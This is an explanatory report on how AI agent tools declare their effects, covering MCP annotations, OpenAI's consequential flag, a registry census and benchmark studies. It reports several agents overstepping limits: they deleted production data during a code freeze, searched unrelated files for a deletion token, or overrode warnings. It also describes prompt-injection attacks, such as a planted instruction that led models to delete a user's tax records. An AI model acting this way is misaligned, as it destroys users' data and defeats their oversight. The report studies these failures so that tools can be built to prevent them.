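|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3B | 17 | 129 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 21 | 118 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 48 | 104 |

The additional turns can't account for the increase. The second set has about 27% more turns (934 instead of 734), while the number of unrequested destructive calls at least doubled for each model. These calls also increased when the conversations withheld a piece of information, such as a name or an amount, instead of a function. Hammer2.1-7B made 152 of them in that set, compared with 77 in the ordinary conversations.

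These four are small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their results may not predict how the strongest agents behave. But Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller commercial model, showed the same tendency. It made 24 unrequested destructive calls in the ordinary conversations and an average of 55 in the two sets with something missing. All these counts use the researchers' wide definition of "destructive", so some of the substitutions would be much less serious than deleting a project.

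The 128 functions' descriptions leave out such effects, but this alone can't explain the difference between the two sets, because the descriptions were equally vague in both. A model that doesn't know what a function does could easily choose it as a substitute, but adding effect labels to the descriptions made no measurable difference to the models' behaviour in an experiment described later.

Another explanation is that some models make a call whenever they can, even if they should stop. The two xLAM models asked no questions in the set of conversations with withheld functions. However, being willing to ask doesn't seem to be enough to prevent unrequested destructive calls. Across all four sets in the benchmark, Qwen3-8B made 256 such calls even though it asked a question instead of acting in 260 turns, while xLAM-2-3B made 241 and asked in only 14 turns.

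Kovalenko and Redchych also mention ClawsBench, in which Li and colleagues had productivity agents work with simulated mail, calendar and document services. Kovalenko and Redchych report that the agents took unsafe actions in "a sizeable share of runs", though on a small set of tasks. ClawsBench doesn't declare its tools' effects, so on its own it can't show how many of these actions a clearer specification would have prevented.

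### Would clearer labels have prevented the damage?

One way to test whether unclear effects caused the harm is to ask whether the agent would still have made each call after seeing an accurate label for it.

| Incident | Would a clearer label have helped? | What else could have prevented or limited the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Perhaps, if it named the environment | A token that worked only in staging, or a delay before the deletion |
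| The personal website | Probably | Access to a test database only |
| The 48,000 files | No, since the agent wrote the script itself | A check for links, or a current copy elsewhere |
| The 87 tables | Doubtful, since the agent overrode a warning | Settings that pointed to a test database |

The case for labels is strongest for the personal website, because the command's name was misleading and one sentence beside the option could have explained that Prisma would erase whatever database it received. Reading that sentence would have corrected the agent if it didn't know that Prisma empties the shadow database. But if the agent knew this and thought the address belonged to a test database, it could have read the sentence and run the command anyway. Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, which fits either explanation.

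Railway offers an MCP server with a fixed set of tools for agents, but the agent at PocketOS sent its request directly to the API, bypassing any warning in those tools' specifications. Even if a general label for `volumeDelete` had reached the agent, it would have been the same for every volume. Railway could have used it to warn that backups would be deleted too, but not that this volume was in production. To learn that, the agent would have had to look up the volume's ID, or Railway would have had to describe the specific deletion before carrying it out.

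The PocketOS agent also had reasons to be cautious that didn't depend on any label. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it had to search through unrelated files to find a token that allowed the deletion. In its explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. That instruction didn't literally cover a request to Railway, but an agent that understood its purpose would have asked first.

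Other agents have made changes despite a clear prohibition. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent did this during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any changes to the live system. A better description of the deletion would have given the agent little more reason to stop, because the freeze prohibited even harmless changes.

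Madden concludes from several such incidents that warnings don't work on AI agents and that toolmakers should remove the dangerous commands altogether. He is promoting a new version of Prisma that does this, and his conclusion goes further than the evidence. The incidents show that warnings sometimes fail, but not how often, because people rarely write about the times when a warning stopped an agent.

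Excessive permissions contributed to every incident in the table. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in staging, and the agent that deleted the 48,000 files was supposed to be working on copies, yet both could change live data. Only the owner of the personal website had knowingly connected the agent to production. If these agents had been able to reach only test copies, their users would probably have lost no more than an afternoon to the same mistakes.

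Backups largely determined how much people permanently lost. PocketOS got its data back, and the website's owner recovered most of the content. But a backup is little use if the call that destroys the data can also destroy the backup. The developer who lost the 48,000 files had kept the project's history in a folder inside the project, where the script deleted much of it too.

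## The formats in which tools declare their effects

MCP defines four annotations, true-or-false fields that a server can attach to each tool to describe its effects. A client can use them to decide, for example, to warn the user about `delete_project` but run `list_tasks` without asking. Any client can read the annotations, whoever wrote the server. But they cover only part of what a user might want to know, and many developers leave out all four.

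### MCP's four fields

The exact definitions appear in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for programmers based on the current version of the standard.

| Field | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | The tool only adds things | True |
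| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | Repeating a call may have an additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as an agent's memory does | True |

A developer promises more by choosing a relaxed setting than a cautious one. For example, setting `destructiveHint` to false means that the tool performs "only additive updates", which has to be true of every call. Setting it to true means only that the tool "may" delete or overwrite something, so it suits a tool that does this on one call in a hundred. A developer who isn't sure should choose the cautious setting.

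Two of the fields also depend on a third. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only if `readOnlyHint` is false, because a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything and is always safe to repeat. `openWorldHint` applies to every tool, since even a read-only search can return untrusted text. So only ten of the 16 possible combinations differ in meaning, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

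A client that ignores these dependencies might, for example, refuse to repeat a harmless lookup because `idempotentHint` is false by default. A developer might also mark the same tool as both read-only and destructive. Under a literal reading of the standard, the client should ignore the destructive label, even though ignoring that label is more dangerous than ignoring the read-only one. A careful client would treat the contradiction as a mistake and ask the user.

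Here is how the project assistant's developer could annotate `delete_project`:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_project",
  "description": "Deletes a project.",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The table below gives the values for all four tools. The dashes mark fields that have no meaning for a read-only tool.

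| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_tasks` | True | – | – | False |
| `create_task` | False | False | False | False |
| `send_update` | False | False, on MCP's wording | False | True |
| `delete_project` | False | True | True | False |

The annotations for emailing the whole team and adding a task to a list differ only in `openWorldHint`. Those for `delete_project` don't show that the call also deletes the backups, or that nobody can undo it. `rename_project` would have the same four values, so a client that used only these fields would have to give the same warning for renaming a project as for deleting it.

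### Why a missing annotation means the worst

The four annotations are optional, and their defaults describe a tool that changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and may reach the outside world. A tool with no annotations is therefore described as riskier than a correctly annotated `delete_project`.

The defaults are so pessimistic because wrongly treating a tool as safe can do much more harm than wrongly treating it as dangerous. If a client wrongly treats `list_tasks` as destructive, the user has to dismiss an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly treats `delete_project` as read-only, the user may lose the project. Similarly, a client that wrongly treats `send_update` as idempotent may repeat the call and email everyone twice. Optimistic defaults would also have made every deletion tool written before the annotations existed look harmless.

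Because of the defaults, a developer needs to declare only the ways in which a tool is safer than the worst case. For `list_tasks`, setting `readOnlyHint` to true and `openWorldHint` to false is enough. But an incomplete annotation can mislead. A developer who sets `readOnlyHint` to false on `create_task` and sets no other hints has also declared, by default, that creating a task may destroy data.

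### How the fields became hints

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no tool annotations. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic proposed them, and the revision of 26 March 2025 added them. The release notes describe them as a way of showing, for example, whether a tool is read-only or destructive. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the MCP blog, recounts the argument that came up during the review.

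Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". When `readOnlyHint` is set to true, the client can't tell from the field whether the tool's author was honest.

Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. He included even `title`, a fifth annotation that holds only a display name, but thought the rule mattered most for the fields that describe how a tool operates. On this view, annotations are useful mainly between parties that already trust each other, such as a company's own client and servers.

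As a compromise, the maintainers called every field a hint and required clients to distrust the hints by default, but allowed a client to rely on them if it has good reason to trust a particular server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) now states that clients "MUST" consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. A stricter note accompanies the field definitions, stating that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

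This rule fits well with the defaults, because each field defaults to its cautious setting. A client that discards an untrusted server's annotations therefore assumes the worst about that server's tools. A dishonest author could gain only by declaring a dangerous tool safe, and the client ignores that declaration. However, harmless tools from honest authors also trigger prompts if the client has no reason to trust those authors.

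Hungerford and colleagues are less worried than Hosmer about `title`. They consider it useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad display name. This seems too relaxed if the client shows the title when it asks for approval. Someone who sees a request to run "List tasks" may well approve it, whatever the tool actually does.

The set of fields has barely changed since 2025, as the maintainers intended. One proposed addition, `taskHint`, ended up elsewhere in the tool specification because it concerned how a tool runs rather than what it does. The July 2026 revision altered much of the protocol, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes, none of them to the four hints.

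### OpenAI's "consequential" flag

OpenAI had an earlier format for GPT Actions, which connect custom versions of ChatGPT to other companies' web services. The builder of an action supplies a machine-readable description of the requests that the service accepts, and can add a field called `x-openai-isConsequential` to each one. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, now filed under "Legacy APIs", explains how ChatGPT uses it:

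| Value of the flag | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| True | Asks the user before every call, with no "always allow" button |
| False | Offers an "always allow" button |
| Missing | Treats GET requests as false and all other requests as true |

The documentation's example of a consequential action is booking a hotel room and paying for it. MCP's `destructiveHint` handles this case badly, because a booking arguably only adds something. The consequential flag avoids this problem because it doesn't specify the type of change. A builder only has to decide whether the user should approve the action every time.

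However, the flag is coarse. In a typical web service, `list_tasks` would be a GET request, while the other three tools would use POST or DELETE. By default, ChatGPT would therefore ask for confirmation before every new task as well as every email and deletion, and the flag wouldn't indicate which of these prompts deserved a stronger warning. OpenAI's flag specifies the client's response without giving the reason for it, whereas MCP's fields describe the tool and let the client choose how to respond.

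The default for GET follows the HTTP standard's definition of safe methods, so it is wrong when a service's owner ignores that definition. If a company had connected a service like the early Backpack, whose delete links sent GET requests, ChatGPT would have offered to "always allow" deletions. The default can also be too strict, because many services use POST for complicated searches that change nothing. In both cases the builder has to notice the problem and set the flag by hand.

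Microsoft uses the same flag and defaults for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its documentation recommends marking any action with side effects in the external system as consequential. It then shows developers how to override the default with an example that sets the flag to false on a request that creates a reminder. Developers can therefore easily switch off the repeated prompts for a call that does change something.

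MCP clients can't fall back on the HTTP method in this way, because when MCP runs over the web, the client sends its requests to the server as POST, including calls to `list_tasks`. Without an annotation, a client can judge a tool only by its name, description and arguments, so MCP's designers had to choose a single default for all tools.

### What servers declare in practice

Trofimov and Novikov measured how often developers use MCP's annotations. On 27 July 2026, they copied the official MCP registry, a public list that then contained 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half of these, which had no web address to connect to, only a program to install. They requested the list of tools from each of the other 9,234 servers, without calling any tools. Of these servers, 4,838 answered, listing 98,291 tools in total, and most of the rest didn't connect.

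At first sight, the annotations look popular, since 74.0% of the tools set at least one field. But a single publisher, `pipeworx-io`, runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, all with every field set. Trofimov and Novikov therefore also give figures without it:

| Share of tools that | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Set at least one field | 74.0% | 52.8% |
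| Set all four fields | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Set no fields | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Declare a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column is a better guide to what a typical developer does. The combination of read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world accounts for 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when the largest publisher is excluded. That publisher seems to have applied the combination in bulk as a template. The template may be accurate for a collection of lookup tools, but it is little evidence that anyone considered each tool separately.

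Many of the labels also carry no information. Developers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of all tools, but they also mark most of these tools as read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint applies to only 12.9% of all tools. Developers mark most of those as only adding things, and the remainder, 3.1% of all tools, as destructive.

Developers declare about 3,000 tools (3.1%) destructive, but the true share may be higher, because more than 25,000 tools, about eight times as many, have no annotations. A client that follows the defaults has to presume that each of these may destroy data. If it warns about all of them, users will see many more warnings caused by missing labels than by declared dangers, and may learn to click through both. If it relaxes the defaults to avoid this, some unlabelled deletion tools will run without a warning.

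The census counts each tool once, however often people use it, so the labels on a few popular servers could matter more than its averages suggest. It also left out many servers that run on the user's own computer, where tools for deleting local files are likely to be. Because the researchers called no tools, they can't tell how many declarations were true.

### What app directories require

Companies that list other developers' tools in their products can require annotations that MCP leaves optional. Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and either `readOnlyHint`, if the tool is read-only, or `destructiveHint`, if it modifies or deletes data. Its directory policy more broadly requires "all applicable annotations". According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing annotations are the most common reason for rejecting submissions, accounting for 30% of rejections.

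The same page gives developers a short example, but it puts `readOnlyHint` beside the tool's name instead of inside the `annotations` object. This may be shorthand, but if a developer copied it exactly, MCP clients would probably treat the tool as having no annotations.

OpenAI requires a tool's developer to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly to true or false, while `idempotentHint` is optional. In a rejection notice quoted in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, OpenAI also asks the developer to justify each setting based on what the tool does. In its developer guidance, OpenAI calls incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection".

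Under MCP's rules, omitting `destructiveHint` has the same effect as setting it to true. OpenAI's stricter requirement is still useful, because a missing field could mean that the developer chose the default or never thought about it. A written justification makes it harder to fill in every field from a template, although a hurried developer could presumably use one for the justifications too.

Some developers have found the requirements frustrating to meet. In *MCP submission blocked*, a developer says they couldn't get past OpenAI's form because it kept asking for the three settings, which the server already provided. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, another developer had received the same rejection twice for an app that gives customers a checkout link. Someone on the forum advised marking the tool as read-only, non-destructive and open-world because it doesn't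 create or change data. But if the payment service saves a record for each new link, the read-only label would conflict with OpenAI's guidelines.

The directories' disagreement with MCP about what "destructive" means causes a larger problem, because a server normally publishes one set of annotations for all its clients. For `send_update`, `destructiveHint` is false on MCP's wording but true under OpenAI's guidelines, so a developer who wants the tool in ChatGPT has to set it to true for every client. For tools in several directories, the field will tend to have the broadest meaning that any of them requires. This makes it safer as a warning, but less useful for distinguishing a tool that deletes a file from one that sends an email.

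### Proposals for new fields

By March 2026, developers had filed five formal proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Hungerford and colleagues list two as drafts, one on trust and sensitivity and one on governance and the user experience. People at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the first together after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. The other three proposals were at an earlier stage and would add the fields `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

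Several of these proposals focus more on where data can flow when an agent combines tools than on what a single tool changes. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Researchers demonstrated such an attack by hiding instructions in the description of a calendar event. The model read them through a calendar tool and could then carry them out with a tool for running code. Neither tool's annotations would have revealed the danger, because it came from having both tools in one session.

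A commenter on Willison's newsletter suggested labelling tools with `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate` (can send data out). A client could then block any combination of tools that has all three labels, or ask the user first. MCP's `openWorldHint` supports this rule poorly because it is true both for a tool that brings in web pages and for one that sends emails. Even with separate fields, some tools would be hard to label. A web search mainly brings text in, but it also sends out the search terms, which could contain a secret.

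The July 2026 revision included none of the proposals. MCP's maintainers have set up a Tool Annotations Interest Group, with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, to consider them together. According to the group's charter, six proposals are now open. The group can recommend changes but not adopt them. Its open questions include whether annotations should be able to vary from call to call, and whether MCP should have "a few well-defined hints" or a richer vocabulary.

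### A small vocabulary or a rich one?

Whether people prefer few or many fields depends partly on how they use agents. According to Hungerford and colleagues, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, so they hardly notice annotations. Companies that adopt MCP for their staff want more annotations than the standard has.

The best argument for keeping the vocabulary small is that developers often don't fill in the fields they already have. Excluding the largest publisher's tools, nearly half have no annotations and fewer than a third have all four. A fifth or sixth field would probably be missing even more often. Each new field also needs a definition that thousands of developers will apply consistently, which has already proved difficult for "destructive".

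Each field also has to affect what clients do. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, wrote that an early draft of the governance proposal didn't make clear "how a client would behave differently" on receiving the new annotations. Hungerford and colleagues make this their first test for any proposal. The existing fields pass it because each can change a decision, such as whether to skip a prompt or retry a failed call. Hungerford and colleagues also ask whether a field is useful without trust, whether it helps with combinations of tools, and whether it needs to be a guarantee, in which case the rule belongs in software that can enforce it.

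The argument for a richer vocabulary is that the four fields don't distinguish between cases that users would want to tell apart. Renaming a project and destroying it have identical annotations, and a free lookup can have the same annotations as one that charges €2. Trofimov and Novikov compared the four fields with what a program would need to recover from failures in a longer task, and found that the fields could not fully express any of these needs. For example, there is no way to declare that one tool undoes another.

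One or two additions seem more promising than a large set. The best candidate is a field for whether the user can undo the change. It would distinguish `rename_project` from `delete_project`, so a client could show its strongest warning only for changes that nobody can reverse. It would also label `send_update` accurately without stretching the word "destructive". Like `readOnlyHint`, it would be of little use from an untrusted server. It would need a narrow definition, such as whether the service offers a way to restore the previous state, because a tool's author can't promise that outsiders won't act on a change before someone reverses it.

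Developers can try out such a field before the standard changes. MCP tools already have a `_meta` field, where anyone can add information under their own names, and Hungerford and colleagues recommend testing ideas there first. This works well inside a company that controls both the client and the server. But an ordinary client won't recognise the new name, so for now the developer of `delete_project` can best warn other people's agents about the backups by adding a sentence to the tool's description.

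## Telling the model what a tool changes

A warning about the backups belongs in the description of `delete_project` because the model is likely to see it there. The client may never show the model the tool's annotations, and even if it does, the model may ignore them. Telling a model what to do about an effect, such as asking the user first, seems more promising than only labelling the effect, but researchers have tested it much less.

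### Which parts of a specification reach the model

MCP defines the fields a server sends to the client, but lets the client decide which of them to put in the model's context, the text the model receives before it responds. Two drafts of MCP's documentation from early 2025, both written with the help of Claude Code, treated annotations as information the model would not receive. *Add documentation for tool annotations* begins its list of purposes with providing information for the user interface "without affecting model context". *Add documentation for annotations in MCP* explains that some information is useful in an interface but not to a model, and would only bloat the context.

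This makes sense for a display title or an icon, but less sense for the fact that a tool destroys data, because the model chooses the tool before the client has a call to show the user.

| Part of the specification | Mainly for | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The model and the programs | Yes, since it has to name the tool it calls |
| Description | The model | Usually |
| Argument schema | The model and the programs | Usually |
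| Title | The user | Depends on the client |
| Annotations | The client | Depends on the client |

Later MCP documents keep roughly this division. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes titles as intended for the interface. If a tool creates something temporary, such as a shopping basket, the current version advises developers to say how long it lasts in the tool's description, "so the model can see it when deciding to create state" (Model Context Protocol). The protocol's maintainers gave an example use for each of the four hints, and all four were decisions for the client.

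Some products pass effect information to the model. MCPProxy, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers, returns a tool's annotations whenever the agent looks it up. It also sorts tools into three kinds of call, `call_tool_read`, `call_tool_write` and `call_tool_destructive`, and an administrator can allow an agent to make only some of them (MCPProxy, *Deep Dive*, 2026). A tool without annotations counts as an ordinary write. Under MCP's pessimistic defaults it would count as destructive, although MCPProxy presents its rule as following those defaults. An unannotated deletion tool would therefore need only the permission for ordinary writes.

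*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company agents, gives the model each tool's mode, its risk level from low to critical, and whether it needs approval. The modes are "read", "write" and "commit". "Commit" covers changes that are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own area, such as publishing something to all of a company's stores. These labels would distinguish `delete_project` from `rename_project`, which MCP's four hints can't do.

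An ordinary client may ignore the label. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source clients and kits for building agents. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive had no effect on whether the user had to approve an ordinary call. The study did not cover what each client shows the model, but a label has no effect if the client neither acts on it nor passes it on. A developer should therefore describe any effect that might change the model's choice in the tool's description, and also set the annotations for clients that use them.

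### Do effect labels change what models do?

Kovalenko and Redchych tested labels that the model could definitely see. They ran the Berkeley test's 800 conversations with eight models, first with the ordinary function descriptions and then with three of MCP's hints (`readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`) added to each description. They took the hints' values from the labels they had made for CAREFUL-Bench. They changed nothing else and did not tell the models to use the hints.

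With the hints, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for seven models and by 1.9 points for the eighth, Hammer2.1-7B. None of these differences was statistically significant. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five, including Qwen3-0.6B and Hammer2.1-7B, which are not in the table.

| Model | Unrequested destructive calls without hints | With hints |
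|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 201 | 193 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 266 | 260 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 241 | 238 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 293 | 300 |
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 301 |
| Falcon3-7B | 366 | 464 |

The hints probably didn't cause the large increase for Falcon3-7B. In a third run, there were no hints, but a simulated user answered the model's questions. The count rose almost as far, to 453, although the user gave only 13 answers in 800 conversations. Counts like these vary a lot from run to run. The small improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5 isn't convincing either, because its count fell from 67 to 40 in the conversations with a long context but rose from 24 to 37 in the ordinary ones.

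The experiment is good evidence that adding `destructiveHint: true` to a tool's description doesn't by itself make small models more careful. Seven of the eight models tested were open models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and the eighth was Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger model might infer from the hint that the tool needs more care.

The hints also didn't quite match the scoring. Kovalenko and Redchych ran the experiment with their earlier majority-vote labels and later scored it with the final, wider ones, so the hints would have described seven functions as non-destructive even though calls to them counted against the model. Of the 201 calls that Claude Haiku 5.5 made without hints, 82 were to those seven functions, so even a model that obeyed every hint could have kept making many of the calls that counted against it.

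Another limit is that the hints added little information. Most models can presumably guess that a function called `delete_message` deletes a message, so a label that repeats this gives them no new reason to stop. CAREFUL-Bench didn't test descriptions of less obvious effects, such as the loss of backups.

### Models rarely ask for permission

A model that understands a call's effects can still make the call without asking the user first. The Berkeley test doesn't reward asking, because the simulated user's messages are written in advance. If the model proposes a deletion and waits for an answer, it gets none and fails the turn for not making the call. In the ordinary conversations, 322 of the 734 turns require a destructive call, and the reference solutions make all of these without confirmation. When Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model to confirm first, its score on this part of the test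 fell by about 1.5 points. Tuning a model to do well on the test would, if anything, train it not to ask.

They therefore added a simulated user who answers according to fixed rules. The user approves a proposed action if the reference solution includes it and refuses otherwise. If the model asks for clarification instead, the user repeats the original request. With this user, the average accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 49.1% to 53.5%.

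Almost all of this gain came from questions about what the user meant. Only 53 of the model's 1,402 destructive calls, or 3.8%, followed a "yes" from the user. Of the 800 conversations, 712 require at least one destructive call. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed six of those 712 with the user confirming every destructive call, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and the other six models completed none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also completed none, though the researchers could afford to run it on only 178 of the 712.

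These figures look worse than they are, because nobody had told the models to ask for permission and the users in this test usually state exactly what they want. Someone who has just dictated a message and told the assistant to send it may not want to confirm it. Asking matters more when the model has chosen the action itself, as when it decides that "clear out the project" means deleting it.

Asking for approval is also useful only if the model acts sensibly on the answer. Qwen3-8B received 38 approvals, but it made the approved call after 11 of them and made no call after 15.

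### How a habit of confirming can attach to tool names

In their earlier work on EffectWorld, Kovalenko and Redchych did tell the models to confirm before any irreversible action. The rule was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 498 tasks in the simulated office, Qwen3-4B, the main model they studied, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. It asked before about two thirds of the deletions but rarely before sending an email. One plausible explanation is that deleting something is obviously irreversible, whereas a model has to think about the recipients to see why an email is too.

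The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. These included correct solutions to office tasks, with a confirmation before each destructive call. Afterwards the model solved more than 99% of new tasks of the same kinds and stopped making destructive calls without confirmation.

They tested whether the habit would carry over by giving the model 547 tasks in the simulated online shop. None of the shop's 17 tools had appeared in the training examples. The irreversible ones placed orders, cancelled them or requested refunds.

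| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7 | 74.4% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 24 | 82.6% |
| After fine-tuning with effects in the descriptions | 19 | 83.9% |
| After fine-tuning with extra examples of declining unsuitable tools | 64 | 73.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at shopping but more likely to spend the user's money without asking. In the training examples, the agent asked the user before every irreversible call, which also meant asking before calls to a few particular tools, such as those for deleting events and sending email. A model could therefore do equally well on the office tasks by learning "ask before using these tools" or "ask before doing anything irreversible". Only the second rule helps with the shopping tasks, because none of those tool names appear there.

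In the third version in the table, the researchers tried to teach the second rule. They wrote each tool's effect into its description, in the style of MCP's annotations. They also gave the tools different names in a third of the office examples, to make the names a less reliable cue. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. But the original model had handled 75% of the purchase tasks correctly, and the difference between 24 and 19 unconfirmed calls is small enough to be chance. Because the researchers changed the descriptions and the names together, it is also unclear which change helped, if either did.

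The last version shows that unrelated training can easily weaken the habit of asking first. The model learned well from the extra examples to decline when none of the available tools suited the request, but it also became more willing to act when one did. It completed only 5% of the refund tasks for delivered orders correctly, compared with 86% after ordinary fine-tuning, because it requested the refunds without asking.

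Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the ordinary fine-tuning with three other small models. Unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45 for the first model, from 2 to 6 for the second, and from 2 to 39 for the third. But before fine-tuning, these models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, so the increase may be partly due to their becoming able to place orders at all. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version described here only once. A company that fine-tunes an agent on its own tools could still have the same problem, and would miss it if it tested the agent only on those tools.

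### Labels combined with instructions

The obvious next experiment would run the same tasks with labels, with an instruction to confirm, with both, and with neither. Kovalenko and Redchych write that they haven't tested an instruction to use the hints. Their closest test used a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned with effects in the descriptions. It had both labels and a rule about irreversible actions, but the fine-tuning makes it hard to tell what the labels contributed.

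Comparing their two projects suggests that the instruction matters. Qwen3-8B confirmed fewer than 1% of its destructive calls in CAREFUL-Bench without an instruction, while the smaller Qwen3-4B, which was given one, usually asked before buying anything in the shop, even before fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it fits the uneven results in the office. A model can follow a rule about irreversible actions only if it knows which actions are irreversible, and a label on the email tool could supply that information.

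According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5 to follow a written confirmation policy when it operates a computer. OpenAI puts a policy for high-risk actions in the system message, and developers can supply their own. Unlike training the model on a fixed list of actions, this lets OpenAI change the policy without retraining the model.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier versions on a test of preserving the user's work, and that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. Neither result separates the effect of tool descriptions from that of training. Some mistakes also depend on facts that no tool description contains, such as who owns the files a tool would delete. In a comparison based on OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.5 was more likely than its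 predecessor to treat existing work as its own.

Some developers try to make the model ask the user first by adding an argument to the tool, such as `confirm`, that the model must set to true before the tool will run. But nothing prevents the model from setting it without asking. Yao and colleagues tested what happens during an attack. A user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft", and the list also contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025". The researchers ran five low-cost models 80 times each on every version of the tool.

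| Version of the deletion tool | Attempts to delete the tax records | Successful deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated as destructive | 180 | 180 |
| Requires `confirm`, which the planted text doesn't mention | 169 | 127 |
| Requires `confirm`, which the planted text mentions | 175 | 172 |

The argument stopped about a quarter of the attempts when the attacker didn't mention it, and almost none when the attacker did. In every successful deletion, the model had "confirmed" something the user knew nothing about. The choice of model mattered much more. Across all three versions, GPT-4o-mini deleted the tax records in 215 of 240 runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to.

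Interfaces can help more if they give guarantees about a tool's effects as well as labeling it. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared interfaces in cases where the data or the agent's permissions changed after the agent made its plan. Interfaces with stronger guarantees about effects reduced unsafe actions by 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 68). The benefit varied between agents, so the figure may not hold for others.

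### What a good description contains

Even if short labels have little effect, descriptions influence which tool a model picks. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that many descriptions on MCP servers leave out or misstate important facts. Thousands explained an argument wrongly or didn't mention what the tool returns. When the researchers altered descriptions, problems with the explanation of what a tool does affected the models' choices most (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%). An agent that picks an archiving tool over `delete_project` has no deletion to confirm, though choosing the right tool isn't the same as using it carefully.

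Developers' own guidance mostly agrees on what to include. The 2025 draft *Add documentation for tool annotations* asks them to be accurate about side effects. Glama's *IA-QA*, an assessment of one server's tools in a public directory, applies the standard that descriptions should "go beyond structured annotations to explain consequences". For a tool that changes something, a useful description answers six questions:

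- What does the call change?
- Where does it make the change, for example in live data or a test copy?
- How long does the change last?
- Can anyone undo it, and how?
- What else does it affect, including other people?
- When should the model ask the user first, or use a different tool?

"Deletes a project" answers only the first of these, and not completely. The project assistant's developer could replace it with this:

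```text
Deletes a project from the team's live workspace, including its
tasks, attachments and backup copies. The project disappears for
everyone on the team, and nobody can restore it. Other projects
are not affected.
```

Use this tool only if the user wants the project deleted. Do not
use it to archive, empty or tidy a project. Before calling it, tell
the user which project you will delete and that its backups will be
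deleted too. Then wait for the user's approval.
```

The first paragraph gives the model facts it couldn't have guessed from the name. The second covers what to do with them. It mentions archiving and tidying to discourage the kind of substitution seen in CAREFUL-Bench. It also has the model tell the user about the backups, since someone who approves "delete the project" may still expect to be able to restore it.

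Most tools need much less description. For `list_tasks`, "Returns the tasks in a project. Changes nothing." is enough. For `send_update`, the developer could write, "Emails the message to everyone on the project immediately. Nobody can recall it, and calling the tool again sends another email." If every description carried a long warning, the model would have more to read and would find it harder to tell which warnings mattered. Glama also advises putting the main action first and keeping descriptions short, because longer ones use more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

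A few extra sentences about the backups would add very little to the cost of running the model, even though the client usually sends the descriptions again each time the model takes a step. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran Claude Haiku 5.5 through all 800 conversations, each conversation took about 11 requests. But 93% of the text the model read came from a cache, a stored copy of text it had already processed, which is much cheaper to use. The whole run cost $2.75, compared with $12.21 at full price.

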